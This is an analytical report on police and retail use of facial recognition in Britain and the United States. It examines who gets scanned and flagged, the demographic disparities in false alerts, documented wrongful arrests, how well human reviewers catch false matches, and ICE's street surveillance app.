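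## Records of police and shop use: who is searched and who is flagged

The National Physical Laboratory could only estimate whom British police search for, by assuming that the people in probe images resemble the people police arrest. Records of actual use are more direct evidence. They are fairly detailed for London's street cameras but much less detailed for retrospective searches, which British police run hundreds of thousands of times a year.

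### Galleries built from arrests

*The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016), the Georgetown University research that Hassein cited, estimated that police could search the faces of about 117 million American adults. Many were in a gallery only because they had a driving licence. But Black people probably made up a larger share of mugshot galleries than of the population, because of unequal arrest rates. The estimate is ten years old, but unequal arrest rates can skew any gallery of arrest photographs.

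Britain's main gallery, the Police National Database, also consists of custody photographs. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that it includes many people who were never charged. Police arrest Black people about 2.7 times as often per head as everyone else, according to the arrest and census figures that the National Physical Laboratory used.

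Deleting photographs would reduce the harm but not necessarily the skew. Suppose police arrest 100 people from one group of 1,000 and 270 from another of the same size, then drop 40% of the cases in each group. If they delete the photographs from the dropped cases, 40 people from the first group and 108 from the second leave the gallery. Members of the second group are still 2.7 times as likely to be in it, but a search can no longer return any of those 148 people by mistake. The police inspectorate for England and Wales found in November 2026 that custody images that should have been deleted were still on file, according to Bot Mutiny.

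### 271 phone scans in South Wales

In officer-initiated facial recognition, an officer picks out a person before the software does anything. South Wales Police, whose area includes Cardiff and Swansea, scanned 257 adults and 14 children this way in 2025. Two of the children were under ten. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, obtained the force's figures under freedom of information law, and the Guardian published them. According to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned, or about 65 people. The table compares that with what two baselines would predict:

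| Baseline | Ethnic minority share | Expected among 271 scans | Their chance of a scan relative to white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local population | 7% | 19 | 4.2 times |
| People arrested | 11% | 30 | 2.6 times |

With so few scans, chance could easily move the 24% by five percentage points in either direction. That is far too little to explain the difference from 11%, let alone 7%.

Geography might explain more of it. About a fifth of Cardiff's residents are from ethnic minorities, a much larger share than in the rest of the force's area. If officers did most of their scans in Cardiff, 24% would be only slightly above the local share. The force could show whether they did by publishing the number of scans in each district. Arrests are a better baseline in one respect, because most people police scan are suspects of some kind. But police also choose whom to arrest, so using arrests as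 the baseline assumes those choices were fair.

Officers also scanned people for very different reasons. In more than half of the scans, they suspected the person of a crime, of being unlawfully at large or of breaching bail. The next most common reason was a risk that the person would harm themselves or others. About one scan in ten was for a suspected missing person, and roughly once a fortnight officers used the software to identify someone who had died. A scan may benefit someone who is lost and confused but not a teenager whom an officer wrongly suspects, so the figures would be more useful if the force gave ethnicity separately for each purpose. Where the software found a match, 48% of cases led to an arrest and a third to no further action.

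Chief Superintendent Tim Morgan of South Wales Police said the software had produced no false alerts for several years and that independent testing had found no discrimination by gender, age or race, according to Swansea Bay News' *Watchdog gives high marks to South Wales Police over facial recognition use*. He may well be right, but officers would have chosen the same 271 people even if the developer had doubled the number of Black and Asian faces in the training set.

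South Wales Police accepted that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality", said each scan depended on the circumstances and promised to keep its approach under review. The ICO had watched the pilot during an audit of the force. It gave feedback rather than formal recommendations because the pilot was so new, according to its *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025).

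In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police, a much larger force, began its own trial of the practice with 100 officers in London. Big Brother Watch (2026) opposes the trial. If each officer scanned one person a week, the trial would produce 5,200 scans a year, about 19 times the South Wales total. That would be enough to compare districts and purposes properly, if the force records both.

### Eight of ten false alerts in London

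Police choose where to put London's live facial recognition cameras and who is on the watchlist, but the cameras scan everyone who passes. Between September 2024 and September 2025, they scanned more than three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST. Police made 962 arrests as a result, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

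The force puts the risk of a false alert for somebody walking past at 0.0003%, or ten errors in three million faces. When an officer receives an alert, the chance that it is false is ten in 2,077, or about one in 200. Both rates are low. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them.

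Eight of the ten were Black. The Metropolitan Police said the sample was very small and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Whether eight in ten meets that standard depends on how many of the people who walked past were Black, since each of them could have set off a false alert. If the software were equally accurate for everyone, and the watchlist gave everyone the same number of lookalikes, the chances would be:

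| Black share of people scanned | Chance that at least eight of ten false alerts are for Black people |
|---|---|
| 13.5% (London's population in 2021) | about 4 in a million |
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

By this calculation, the imbalance is statistically insignificant only if about half of the people scanned were Black. That seems unlikely, since the highest Black share of any London borough's population at the 2021 census was about 27%, although the crowd outside a particular station can be very different. The force may have used another comparison, such as one based on the people who triggered alerts rather than everyone who walked past. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of the gap, but chance is still a poor explanation for it.

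However, they do not show that the software was at fault. If the watchlist contained a large share of Black men, the watchlist imbalance effect would have produced more false alerts for Black men walking past, even if the software was equally accurate for every group. The crowd, the watchlist and the software could each have contributed, and more representative training data would address only the software. To separate these causes, the force could send volunteers from each group past its cameras, first with its usual watchlist and then with one that has equal numbers from every group.

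### Correct alerts that led to no arrest

Most people the cameras flagged were on the watchlist, but more than half of the alerts did not lead to an arrest. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, about 1,100 correct alerts led to no arrest.

Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the cameras, reports in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that in 2025 officers stopped 925 people because of the cameras and took no further action against them, compared with 1,130 arrests. The cameras produced only 12 false alerts that year, according to a motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Even if all 12 had led to stops, software errors would explain about 1% of the 925.

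The rest follow from who is on the watchlist. It can include people under court orders, such as sex offenders with conditions on where they may go, as well as people wanted for arrest. An officer may stop someone under such an order, find that they are complying and let them go. Some of these checks probably protect the public, and a court may have imposed the conditions for good reason. But Garbett points out that many orders predate the widespread use of the cameras, so the judges may not have expected them to lead to repeated street stops. She also reports that police have no duty to give people a record of the stop, though a record could help someone explain to an employer why they were late.

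The ethnicity of those 925 people would reveal more about unequal treatment than the ethnicity of the ten whom the software misidentified. If 30% of them were Black, for example, about 278 Black Londoners would have had a fruitless stop in a year. Perfect software would have spared at most 12 people such a stop, counting all ethnicities.

### Where the vans park

The Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition 23 times in 2023, 180 times in 2024 and 231 times in 2025. Garbett says the deployments fall disproportionately in areas where the share of Black, Asian or mixed-ethnicity residents is above the London average. One of her examples is Newham in east London, where the force had used the technology 31 times since the council voted against it in January 2023. That is about 7% of the force's deployments over those three years, more than twice what Newham would have if deployments were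 divided equally among the 32 boroughs the force polices.

Most deployments are at what the force calls hotspots. Its policy defines a hotspot as an area about 300 to 500 metres across where crime, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Officers can establish this from crime data, intelligence or their own experience of where crime is likely. Garbett says the force told her that arrests made with the cameras do not count towards an area's crime rate. If so, those arrests cannot directly justify bringing the cameras back to the same area.

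The policy compares places within each command area, so every part of London, even the safest, has streets that qualify. It therefore doesn't fully explain the choice of boroughs, because someone still has to decide which of those streets get a van and how often. Croydon, in south London, received the country's first permanent cameras. High crime may be a good reason to choose one place over another, and residents of a high-crime area have the most to gain if the cameras catch violent people. To judge whether the choices are fair, an outsider would need to compare how often the force visited hotspots with similar crime rates but different populations.

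Where cameras are placed affects who is wrongly flagged, even when the software has the same error rate for every group. If a group makes up 15% of a city's population but 30% of the people who pass the cameras, its members will account for about 30% of the false alerts.

Garbett also found that nearly every watchlist was larger than the one before, and suspects that the force adds names to a standing list instead of choosing people likely to be in the area. Longer lists may offset some of the benefit of better software.

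### The shops that Rite Aid chose

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in some of its shops between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. According to a December 2023 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, about 80% of the chain's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where they were not.

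Those percentages imply that a shop was six times as likely to have the software if it was in an area where white people were not the largest group, a bigger difference than they first suggest. If 100 out of 1,000 shops had the software, 60 of them would be among the 200 shops in those areas and 40 among the other 800. That is 30% of the shops in those areas and 5% of the rest.

The commission also found that false alerts were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. The two disparities multiply. If shoppers in one group are six times as likely to enter a shop with cameras, and a scan there is twice as likely to produce a false alert, they face 12 times the risk of a false alert each time they visit a shop. Better training data could at most remove the factor of two, which would still leave them with six times the risk.

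Rite Aid enrolled tens of thousands of people in its gallery, often from poor-quality CCTV stills or pictures that employees took on their phones. Over five days, the software generated more than 900 alerts for one enrolled person in more than 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles, more shops than anyone could have visited in that time. One very poor photograph may have matched hundreds of strangers. Employees asked customers to leave because of some of these alerts. A simple rule against enrolling blurred pictures would have prevented many of the alerts, whatever the make-up of the training set.

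The settlement bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company disputed the allegations and said the system was a pilot that it had run in a limited number of shops and ended more than three years earlier. The case never went to trial, so no court tested the commission's figures.

### Retrospective searches without good records

Retrospective searches are the hardest to assess for selection, although police across Britain rely on them. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, gives the inspectorate's count in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). UK police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match. The count does not separate searches that found the right person from those that returned only wrong faces.

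The share was 56% before police chiefs briefly raised the threshold in 2024. If the counts cover the same kind of search, police now get possible matches more often than they did then. In 2025, the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The Home Office later asked it to inspect these searches because of the bias the National Physical Laboratory had found.

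The inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators had not known that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries before anyone acted on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Users had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which made the results less reliable. New software can tolerate some blur, but it cannot determine which of several people in a picture the officer meant to search for.

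Police do not always log their searches, which is the most serious finding about who is selected. To compare the people it searches for with the people it arrests, a force would need to record at least the apparent ethnicity of the person in each probe image, the alleged offence and the outcome. Without these records, nobody can tell whether officers are more likely to run a CCTV still through the database when the suspect is Black. The South Wales phone scans drew attention partly because the force had counted them. The far more numerous retrospective searches could show a larger disparity or none.

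Other inspections have found similar weaknesses. In August 2026 the ICO reported on five forces and made 107 recommendations. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the ICO told forces to keep clear records of what personal information they use, where it comes from and who receives it. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied better with data protection rules when using live facial recognition than when running retrospective searches. That is understandable, since a van with cameras on its roof draws more attention from campaigners and journalists than a search at a desk.

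Good records can lead police to change how they use facial recognition. Essex Police paused its live deployments after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Without a record of whom its software flags, a force would have no reason to pause.

### Arrests across American cities

All these records describe people whom police or shops scanned, and they do not show whether face recognition made policing more unequal. Thaddeus Johnson, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues tried to find out by comparing American cities.

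*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022), the first study by Johnson and colleagues, covered 1,136 cities and found a wider gap between Black and white arrest rates where police used face recognition. Johnson and colleagues suggested several reasons, including too few Black faces in training data, officers' excessive trust in the software and officers' own biases. A more representative dataset could fix only the first of these, and the study could not separate its effect from those of the others.

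A later study, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Violent crime fell in cities whose police adopted the technology, relative to the others, and racial gaps in arrests for violent offences did not widen. The two studies' results could both be true, because the later study's finding on racial gaps covers only violent offences. Police might use the software fairly evenly across racial groups in murder cases, where detectives search for whoever is on the video, but less evenly for minor offences, where they have more choice about which cases to pursue.

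Neither study can establish what caused the differences. In a comparison between cities, the differences may come from whatever led some cities to buy the software. A police department with a large budget and an aggressive approach to street crime might both buy face recognition and arrest more Black people, even if it hardly used the software. The second study is stronger because it follows the same cities over time, which removes the effect of differences between them that stay constant. But a city may adopt face recognition in the same year that it hires more detectives or installs more cameras, and those could reduce violence on their own.

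The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Suppose police in a city make 20,000 arrests a year, 30% of them of Black people, and face recognition leads to 100 more. Even if all 100 were of Black people, the Black share would rise only from 30% to 30.3%. A large change in that share would therefore require either very heavy use of the software or another cause. Researchers could compare arrests that began with a match to other arrests in the same city, but they would need search logs, which many police forces do not keep.

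## Wrongful arrests and the people who check matches

Lawsuits can sometimes show how a facial recognition search led to a particular arrest, which studies of whole cities cannot do, because lawyers obtain police reports and warrant applications. The accounts in these lawsuits are one-sided, and courts have tested few of them, but they describe what officers did in far more detail than arrest statistics do.

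### How many cases are known

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. In April, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by the ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler, listed fourteen. The ACLU's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed on 10 June, gives fifteen. Two later reports each add a person not among those fifteen, bringing the total to at least seventeen by December 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in a Kentucky cheque fraud case in 2024, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a 38-year-old father from Florida, whom Payne calls Nick.

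The ACLU knew of only seven cases in 2024. Part of the increase since then comes from old cases that surfaced only recently. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail after her arrest in June 2021, but her case didn't become public until April 2026. The complaint gives both the arrest date and the date of publicity for twelve cases, and half of those took at least eleven months to become public, so many wrongful arrests from 2026, if there were any, would still be unknown.

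Some wrongful arrests may never become known. Some defendants did not know that face recognition had played a part in their arrest, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of a Washington Post investigation. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* reports that New York public defenders know of a man who spent a month in detention in 2022 after a match, and suspect there are others. Other cases remain in dispute. Jacksonville police arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 drug deal after a 2015 face recognition search. He said the match was false but could not get the records he needed to challenge it.

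### From a restaurant camera to a warrant

The most detailed public account concerns Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old white man who fishes for crab. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never visited Jacksonville Beach.

The trouble began when an officer used a phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's CCTV footage. The man's face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The ACLU believes police searched with this picture, although the investigator had the footage itself.

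A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and told the investigator that it had produced a "93% match on facial features". That figure is a similarity score, not the probability that the match is correct. The ACLU says the sergeant did not mention how many other faces the search had returned or how they had scored. The investigator might have given the match less weight if the next face on the list had scored 92%.

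The investigator phoned Dillon, who denied everything and described a scar that runs from his hairline to his nose. A month later, an officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs. She had been busy on the night of the incident and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Police never showed the girl photographs.

By then the investigator had good reasons for doubt. The manager had called the man a regular customer, which Dillon could hardly have been. Licence plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. In the warrant application, the investigator told the judge about the 93% match and the manager's choice but left out all the reasons for doubt. A deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors cleared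 him after he sent them text messages indicating that he had been at work on the day of the incident, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

None of the agencies involved had a policy of treating a match as proof. Under Jacksonville Beach's written rules, results were "strictly investigative leads", although the ACLU says the rules did not specify what further evidence an officer needed. News From The States reports that Jacksonville's sheriff had said he would probably throw out an officer who offered a match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs FACES, the search system that police used, according to the ACLU's June complaint. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) reports that the office insisted results are "never matches"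 and blamed the officer who made the decision.

### Line-ups that repeat the software's mistake

The warrant application presented the manager's choice as separate evidence, even though police had built the line-up around the software's result. In a photo line-up, police place the suspect's picture among pictures of people who resemble him. If they suspect an innocent man because of a rumour, he may look nothing like the culprit, and a witness who guesses among six photographs has a one in six chance of picking him. If software chose him as one of the closest faces among millions, he probably looks like the culprit. The other five people were chosen to resemble him and usually look less like the culprit, so a witness who remembers the culprit's face may well pick him. According to the ACLU, a witness picked the wrong person from such a line-up in more than half of the fifteen cases.

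Three of those arrests took place in Detroit. In 2019 police arrested Michael Oliver, whose arms were covered in tattoos that the suspect did not have. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams for theft and held him for about 30 hours. The search used a CCTV still so poor that a human has a hard time telling whether it shows Williams, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a facial recognition search and a photo line-up, and held her for 11 hours. She was eight months pregnant, unlike the woman in the CCTV footage, so any officer who had watched the footage could have seen the mistake on meeting her. Detroit has since barred officers from seeking a warrant based only on a match and a line-up.

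After a violent assault, police in St. Louis, Missouri, ran a facial recognition search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and the software proposed Christopher Gatlin. The Federation holds that no one could be reliably identified from such a picture, and police had no good evidence to support the match. Gatlin spent 17 months in custody and took two years to clear his name.

In other cases, the only check was an officer who compared the two photographs, already knowing that software had selected one for its similarity to the other. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, did not wait for fingerprint and DNA results that would have pointed away from Nijeer Parks.

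### Suspects in the wrong state

The simplest check on several of the matches would have been to ask the people identified where they were at the time. In Maryland, someone impersonated bank customers and withdrew their money. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a search and replied with Kimberlee Williams's name. The bank told police in one county that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. It told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized".

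The detectives compared the photographs and thought the two women looked alike. Williams had never been to Maryland, and her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time. One of the frauds also involved a cheque made out to an unfamiliar name, which Yu and Wessler say the police never investigated.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, became a suspect in a series of bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that, according to her lawsuit, a police investigator ran a search using the photo on a fake ID the thief had used, and the software returned Lipps's picture from social media. The photo on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it, so even a correct match might have led police to the wrong woman. Lipps also says that her build, features and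 tattoos differed from those of the woman on CCTV.

A detective in Fargo requested a warrant, and Lipps was in custody from July 2025 until Christmas Eve. Part of that time was for alleged probation violations in an older, unrelated case. Bank records showing she was in Tennessee cleared her, but by then she had lost her home and car.

Even two eyewitnesses may not be enough to prevent a wrongful arrest. Prosecutors in Jacksonville told Action News Jax that an 85% match and two eyewitnesses had given them probable cause against Jalil Richardson, who turned out to have been in North Carolina. In Osorio's case, a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that police may not arrest someone "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". That rule might not have protected Richardson or Dillon, because police could point to witnesses who had apparently corroborated the match.

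### Whether better training data would have prevented the arrests

More representative training data could have helped in two ways. If the culprit was in the gallery, better software might have ranked the culprit above the innocent person. If the culprit was absent and police used a match threshold, better software might have scored every face below it. But if the culprit was absent and police just looked at a list of the closest faces, better software would only have changed which innocent people were on the list.

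The published accounts rarely say which of these situations applied, and they give no details of the training data. The table therefore offers judgements, not findings:

| Person arrested | What else went wrong | Chance that better data would have prevented the arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman | Line-up built on the match; police overlooked her pregnancy | Fair |
| Robert Williams, a Black man | Very poor image; line-up built on the match | Some |
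| Christopher Gatlin, a Black man | Hooded, partly hidden face; no corroboration | Slight |
| Robert Dillon, a white man | Photograph of a screen; police ignored evidence that he was elsewhere | Very slight |
| Angela Lipps, a white woman | Photograph from a fake ID; police did not establish where she was | Very slight |

Woodruff's chance is the highest because false positives tend to be most common for Black women, as in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec program. Training on more photographs of Black women might well have reduced the risk to her. Dillon and Lipps belong to groups that are usually well represented in training data.

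Dillon's case also suggests that a good algorithm offers limited protection. FACES uses algorithms from Idemia, according to Biometric Update. Idemia's software made no errors at suitable thresholds in the British laboratory's test, though police in Florida may have had an older version. If they did use FACES, the result that led to Dillon's arrest came from the software of a company that had worked to narrow its error gaps.

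Nine of the ten people in wrongful arrest cases public by August 2025 were Black, Biometric Update reported. That share depends on whom police search for and which cases reach a lawyer, as well as on the software, so it cannot measure the software's bias. Three of the ten arrests were in Detroit, where most residents are Black. More recent cases include white people, but this does not disprove bias, since software that makes more mistakes on Black faces still makes some on white ones. Arrests like theirs would continue even if every group had the same error rate.

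### How often people catch a false match

In nearly all these cases, at least one person compared the two faces and missed the mistake. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), a study sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, measured how often that happens. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on 2,290 good portraits of 2,087 people, removed twins and looked for pairs of different people with high similarity scores.

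They sorted these pairs into three bands. A pair in the lowest band would count as a match at a threshold that allowed one false positive in 1,000 comparisons, but not at one that allowed one in 10,000. The middle band covered rates from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the highest covered rates from one in 100,000 to one in a million. They took the three highest-scoring pairs in each band for each algorithm.

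The 801 volunteers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged twelve pairs from one algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. They had no time limit and did not know the software's scores. They wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band and 21% in the highest, so the share they missed more than doubled, while the share they detected fell from 91.5% to 79%. Edakoth and colleagues mistakenly write at one point that detection dropped by more than half.

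The volunteers also confirmed only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person, partly because an answer of "not sure" counted as a rejection. A police force that let such reviewers overrule its software would lose about a third of its correct leads.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. The study's sensitivity scores imply that, in the highest band, volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the four algorithms and 29% from the worst one, even though all four were similarly accurate by the usual tests. A police force that compares products only by accuracy could therefore buy the one whose mistakes its officers are least able to catch.

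### Fewer errors, closer lookalikes

A weak algorithm may match two people who look clearly different, and a reviewer can easily reject the match. As software improves, the errors that remain involve people who really do look alike, and these fool humans as well. A larger gallery also makes wrong matches harder to catch because it contains closer lookalikes. FACES, for example, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022.

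Edakoth and colleagues varied the threshold but not the training data, so they did not directly test whether better training makes errors harder to catch. They cite earlier work in which newer algorithms made human review harder. More representative data would probably have the same effect. If a developer trained its software to tell apart most of the Black women it used to confuse, the remaining false matches would mostly be between women an officer would also confuse.

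That does not make better software a bad bargain, as a calculation for a million comparisons of different people shows. The middle band's rate comes from the study's sensitivity scores:

| Band | False positives | Share that volunteers accept | False positives left after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 900 | 8.5% | 77 |
| Middle | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| Highest | 9 | 21% | 2 |

A threshold at the bottom of the lowest band lets in errors from all three bands, and volunteers miss about 88 of them. A threshold at the bottom of the highest band lets in only the nine errors in that band, and volunteers miss about two. (One more error in a million would score above all three bands, where the researchers had no pairs to test.) Fewer errors get through at the stricter threshold, but volunteers are more than twice as likely to miss each one. The danger is that officers will trust a person's confirmation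 as much as before, even though it is weaker evidence.

In practice, the people who check matches could do better or worse than the volunteers. The volunteers saw the hardest pairs in each band, and trained examiners would probably do better. But police work with worse pictures and usually know that the software has reported a match. An officer who has just read "93% match" judges the faces with that score in mind. The ACLU states that even professional examiners erred about 30% of the time in simulated face recognition tasks.

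People also have biases. Dooley's 2022 study tested volunteers and software on the same face-matching questions. Both tended to do worse on women and on people with darker skin, and to a similar degree, although the software was more accurate overall. Human review may therefore leave the gap in error rates between groups largely unchanged. Edakoth and colleagues do not report results separately by the race of the people pictured, so their experiment cannot settle this.

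### Wrongful arrests as a share of searches

The seventeen known cases in the country don't show how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest. New York police made 2,878 arrests that resulted from face recognition in the first five years they used it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If 1% of those arrests had been of the wrong person, that would be about 29 wrongful arrests in one city, more than the national total of known cases. The department disputes that matches have led it to make false arrests, and told Gothamist that it does not use the technology to establish probable cause (*Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD’s use of facial recognition*).

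Searches far outnumber arrests. Police run more than 8,000 searches a month through FACES alone, or about 96,000 a year, and the ACLU believes nobody audits them for accuracy. The known cases are an undercount, so dividing them by the number of searches would give a reassuringly small but meaningless figure.

Case reports also omit the people a search helps. If a detective suspects an innocent man and the software correctly identifies somebody else, the innocent man may never learn of it, and he has no reason to sue. The Federation reports that police in New Delhi identified almost 3,000 missing children with face recognition. But neither collection of cases is a fair sample, because police publicise their successes and lawyers publicise police failures.

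Wrongful arrests happened before police had face recognition, because witnesses sometimes pick the wrong person from line-ups. To find out whether the software has made wrongful arrests more or less common, a police force could follow a random sample of its searches to their outcomes. It would need to record whether the software returned the right person, whether an officer accepted a wrong match and whether independent evidence later confirmed the arrest. It could then compare the results with similar cases in which detectives had a picture of the suspect but ran no search.

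## Surveillance when recognition works as intended

Nicole Cleland's complaint concerns software that apparently identified her correctly, unlike the software error that led to Robert Dillon's night in jail. In January 2026 Cleland was acting as a legal observer of immigration officers near Minneapolis. A Border Patrol agent stopped her car, addressed her by name and, by her account, told her face recognition had identified her. Three days later she lost her membership in Global Entry, which speeds approved travellers through US border checks, according to the AI Incident Database's *Mobile Fortify*.

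Nobody has shown that the scan led to the loss, but there is a way it could have. Court records from an observer's lawsuit in Maine show that information held by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can be used in border screening, as the journalist Anthony Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. More accurate software would not have helped Cleland, because the software identified her correctly. Lyons and Stanley claim that serious harm remains even when every match is correct. One can test that claim by asking what fewer errors would have changed in the best-documented cases.

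### Immigration officers with phones

ICE officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they meet on the street. The officer takes a photograph, and the app searches for a match in a system that Customs and Border Protection built for travellers. If it finds none, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips and search the government's largest store of biometric records. According to an internal document summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, people get no chance to decline, officers may scan citizens as well as immigrants, and the government keeps every photograph for 15 years, even if it matches nobody.

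ICE had previously limited face recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation. By January 2026, officers had used the face recognition app Mobile Fortify in the field more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago described in Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent agency, says "strict limits" apply to the data. Illinois calls the result a de facto biometric registry of people inside the country, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*.

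Local police have a similar app. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* reported in June 2026 that the app compares a face with more than 250 million government records, then shows the officer either an instruction not to detain the person or a reference code for ICE. About 1,300 police agencies take part in the programme the app seems to be meant for. If each agency scanned one person a week, they would add 67,600 photographs a year, and more than a million before the department had to delete the first.

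Accuracy matters a good deal here because even a very low error rate can produce many false matches in a gallery this large. Suppose each of the 250 million records holds one face, and the software wrongly matches one pair in a billion. By the formula for large galleries, 22% of searches for people with no record would still return a match. Lowering that to 1% would require an error rate of one in 25 billion. Street photographs make this harder because, as Stanley notes, they often have poor resolution and other people in the background. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that Mobile Fortify returned two different wrong names for a detained woman in Oregon. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status.

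Better software would therefore reduce one serious harm, the detention of people the app mistakes for someone else. It might also help citizens prove who they are when officers stop them. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue that Black migrants face both more errors and more scans. Their evidence on errors is *Gender Shades*, which tested software that guesses gender, but NIST's results for West African faces also suggest more errors.

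The argument about face scans does not depend on error rates. In early 2026, the federal government sent thousands of immigration officers to Minnesota in Operation Metro Surge. Officers went to places they associated with immigrants, and because they could not know anyone's status in advance, they collected information on citizens too. Eliminating differences in error rates between demographic groups would not in itself have changed where officers went.

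A more accurate app makes the arrest of an immigrant without papers more likely. A supporter of the deportation campaign would call that the app's purpose, so whether it counts as harm depends on one's view of the deportations. The storage of photographs is easier to judge because it affects people whom nobody wants to deport. According to the Federation of American Scientists, citizens at the border can choose whether to use face recognition, and the government deletes their photographs after 12 hours. Non-citizens must take part, and the government keeps their photographs for 75 years. If an officer photographs a citizen on the street, the photograph stays on file for about 15 years, however accurate the match.

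The system was still growing in October 2026. ICE was linking data across its enforcement systems and already had 12 AI applications in use, according to another article by Kimery, *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily find out how accurate the tools are. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* reports that DHS's January 2026 AI inventory gives little detail about how immigration enforcement tools perform.

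### From one protest to the next

The 2015 Baltimore protests, which Hassein cited, are the best-known American case of face recognition in a crowd. The main evidence is marketing material that the ACLU published in 2016. In it, Geofeedia, a company that monitored social media for police, said that officers had run protesters' photographs through face recognition, found people with outstanding warrants and arrested them from the crowd. Marketing material is poor evidence of how many people this happened to, but better evidence that the company thought police wanted correct matches. The warrants may all have been valid, but police found these people by searching a protest, so people with warrants were more likely to be arrested if they attended.

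In June 2026 the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, acknowledged at a congressional hearing that the department had used face recognition on protesters. NPR reports that the department had identified people at protests in Oregon who were also at protests outside Delaney Hall, an immigration detention centre in New Jersey.

To connect someone with two protests, the software has to recognise them twice, so gains in accuracy compound. If software finds the right person in 70% of photographs and its failures are independent, it would link a given protester to two events 49% of the time and to three events 34% of the time. If better software finds the right person in 95% of photographs, those figures rise to 90% and 86%. The improvement also makes the department less likely to place someone at a protest they never attended, but it increases the harm to people who attended lawfully.

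Some of the people Mullin mentioned may have committed crimes, which would be a good reason to identify them. But attending two protests is not a crime, and the report of the hearing does not distinguish people who may have committed crimes from those who only attended protests.

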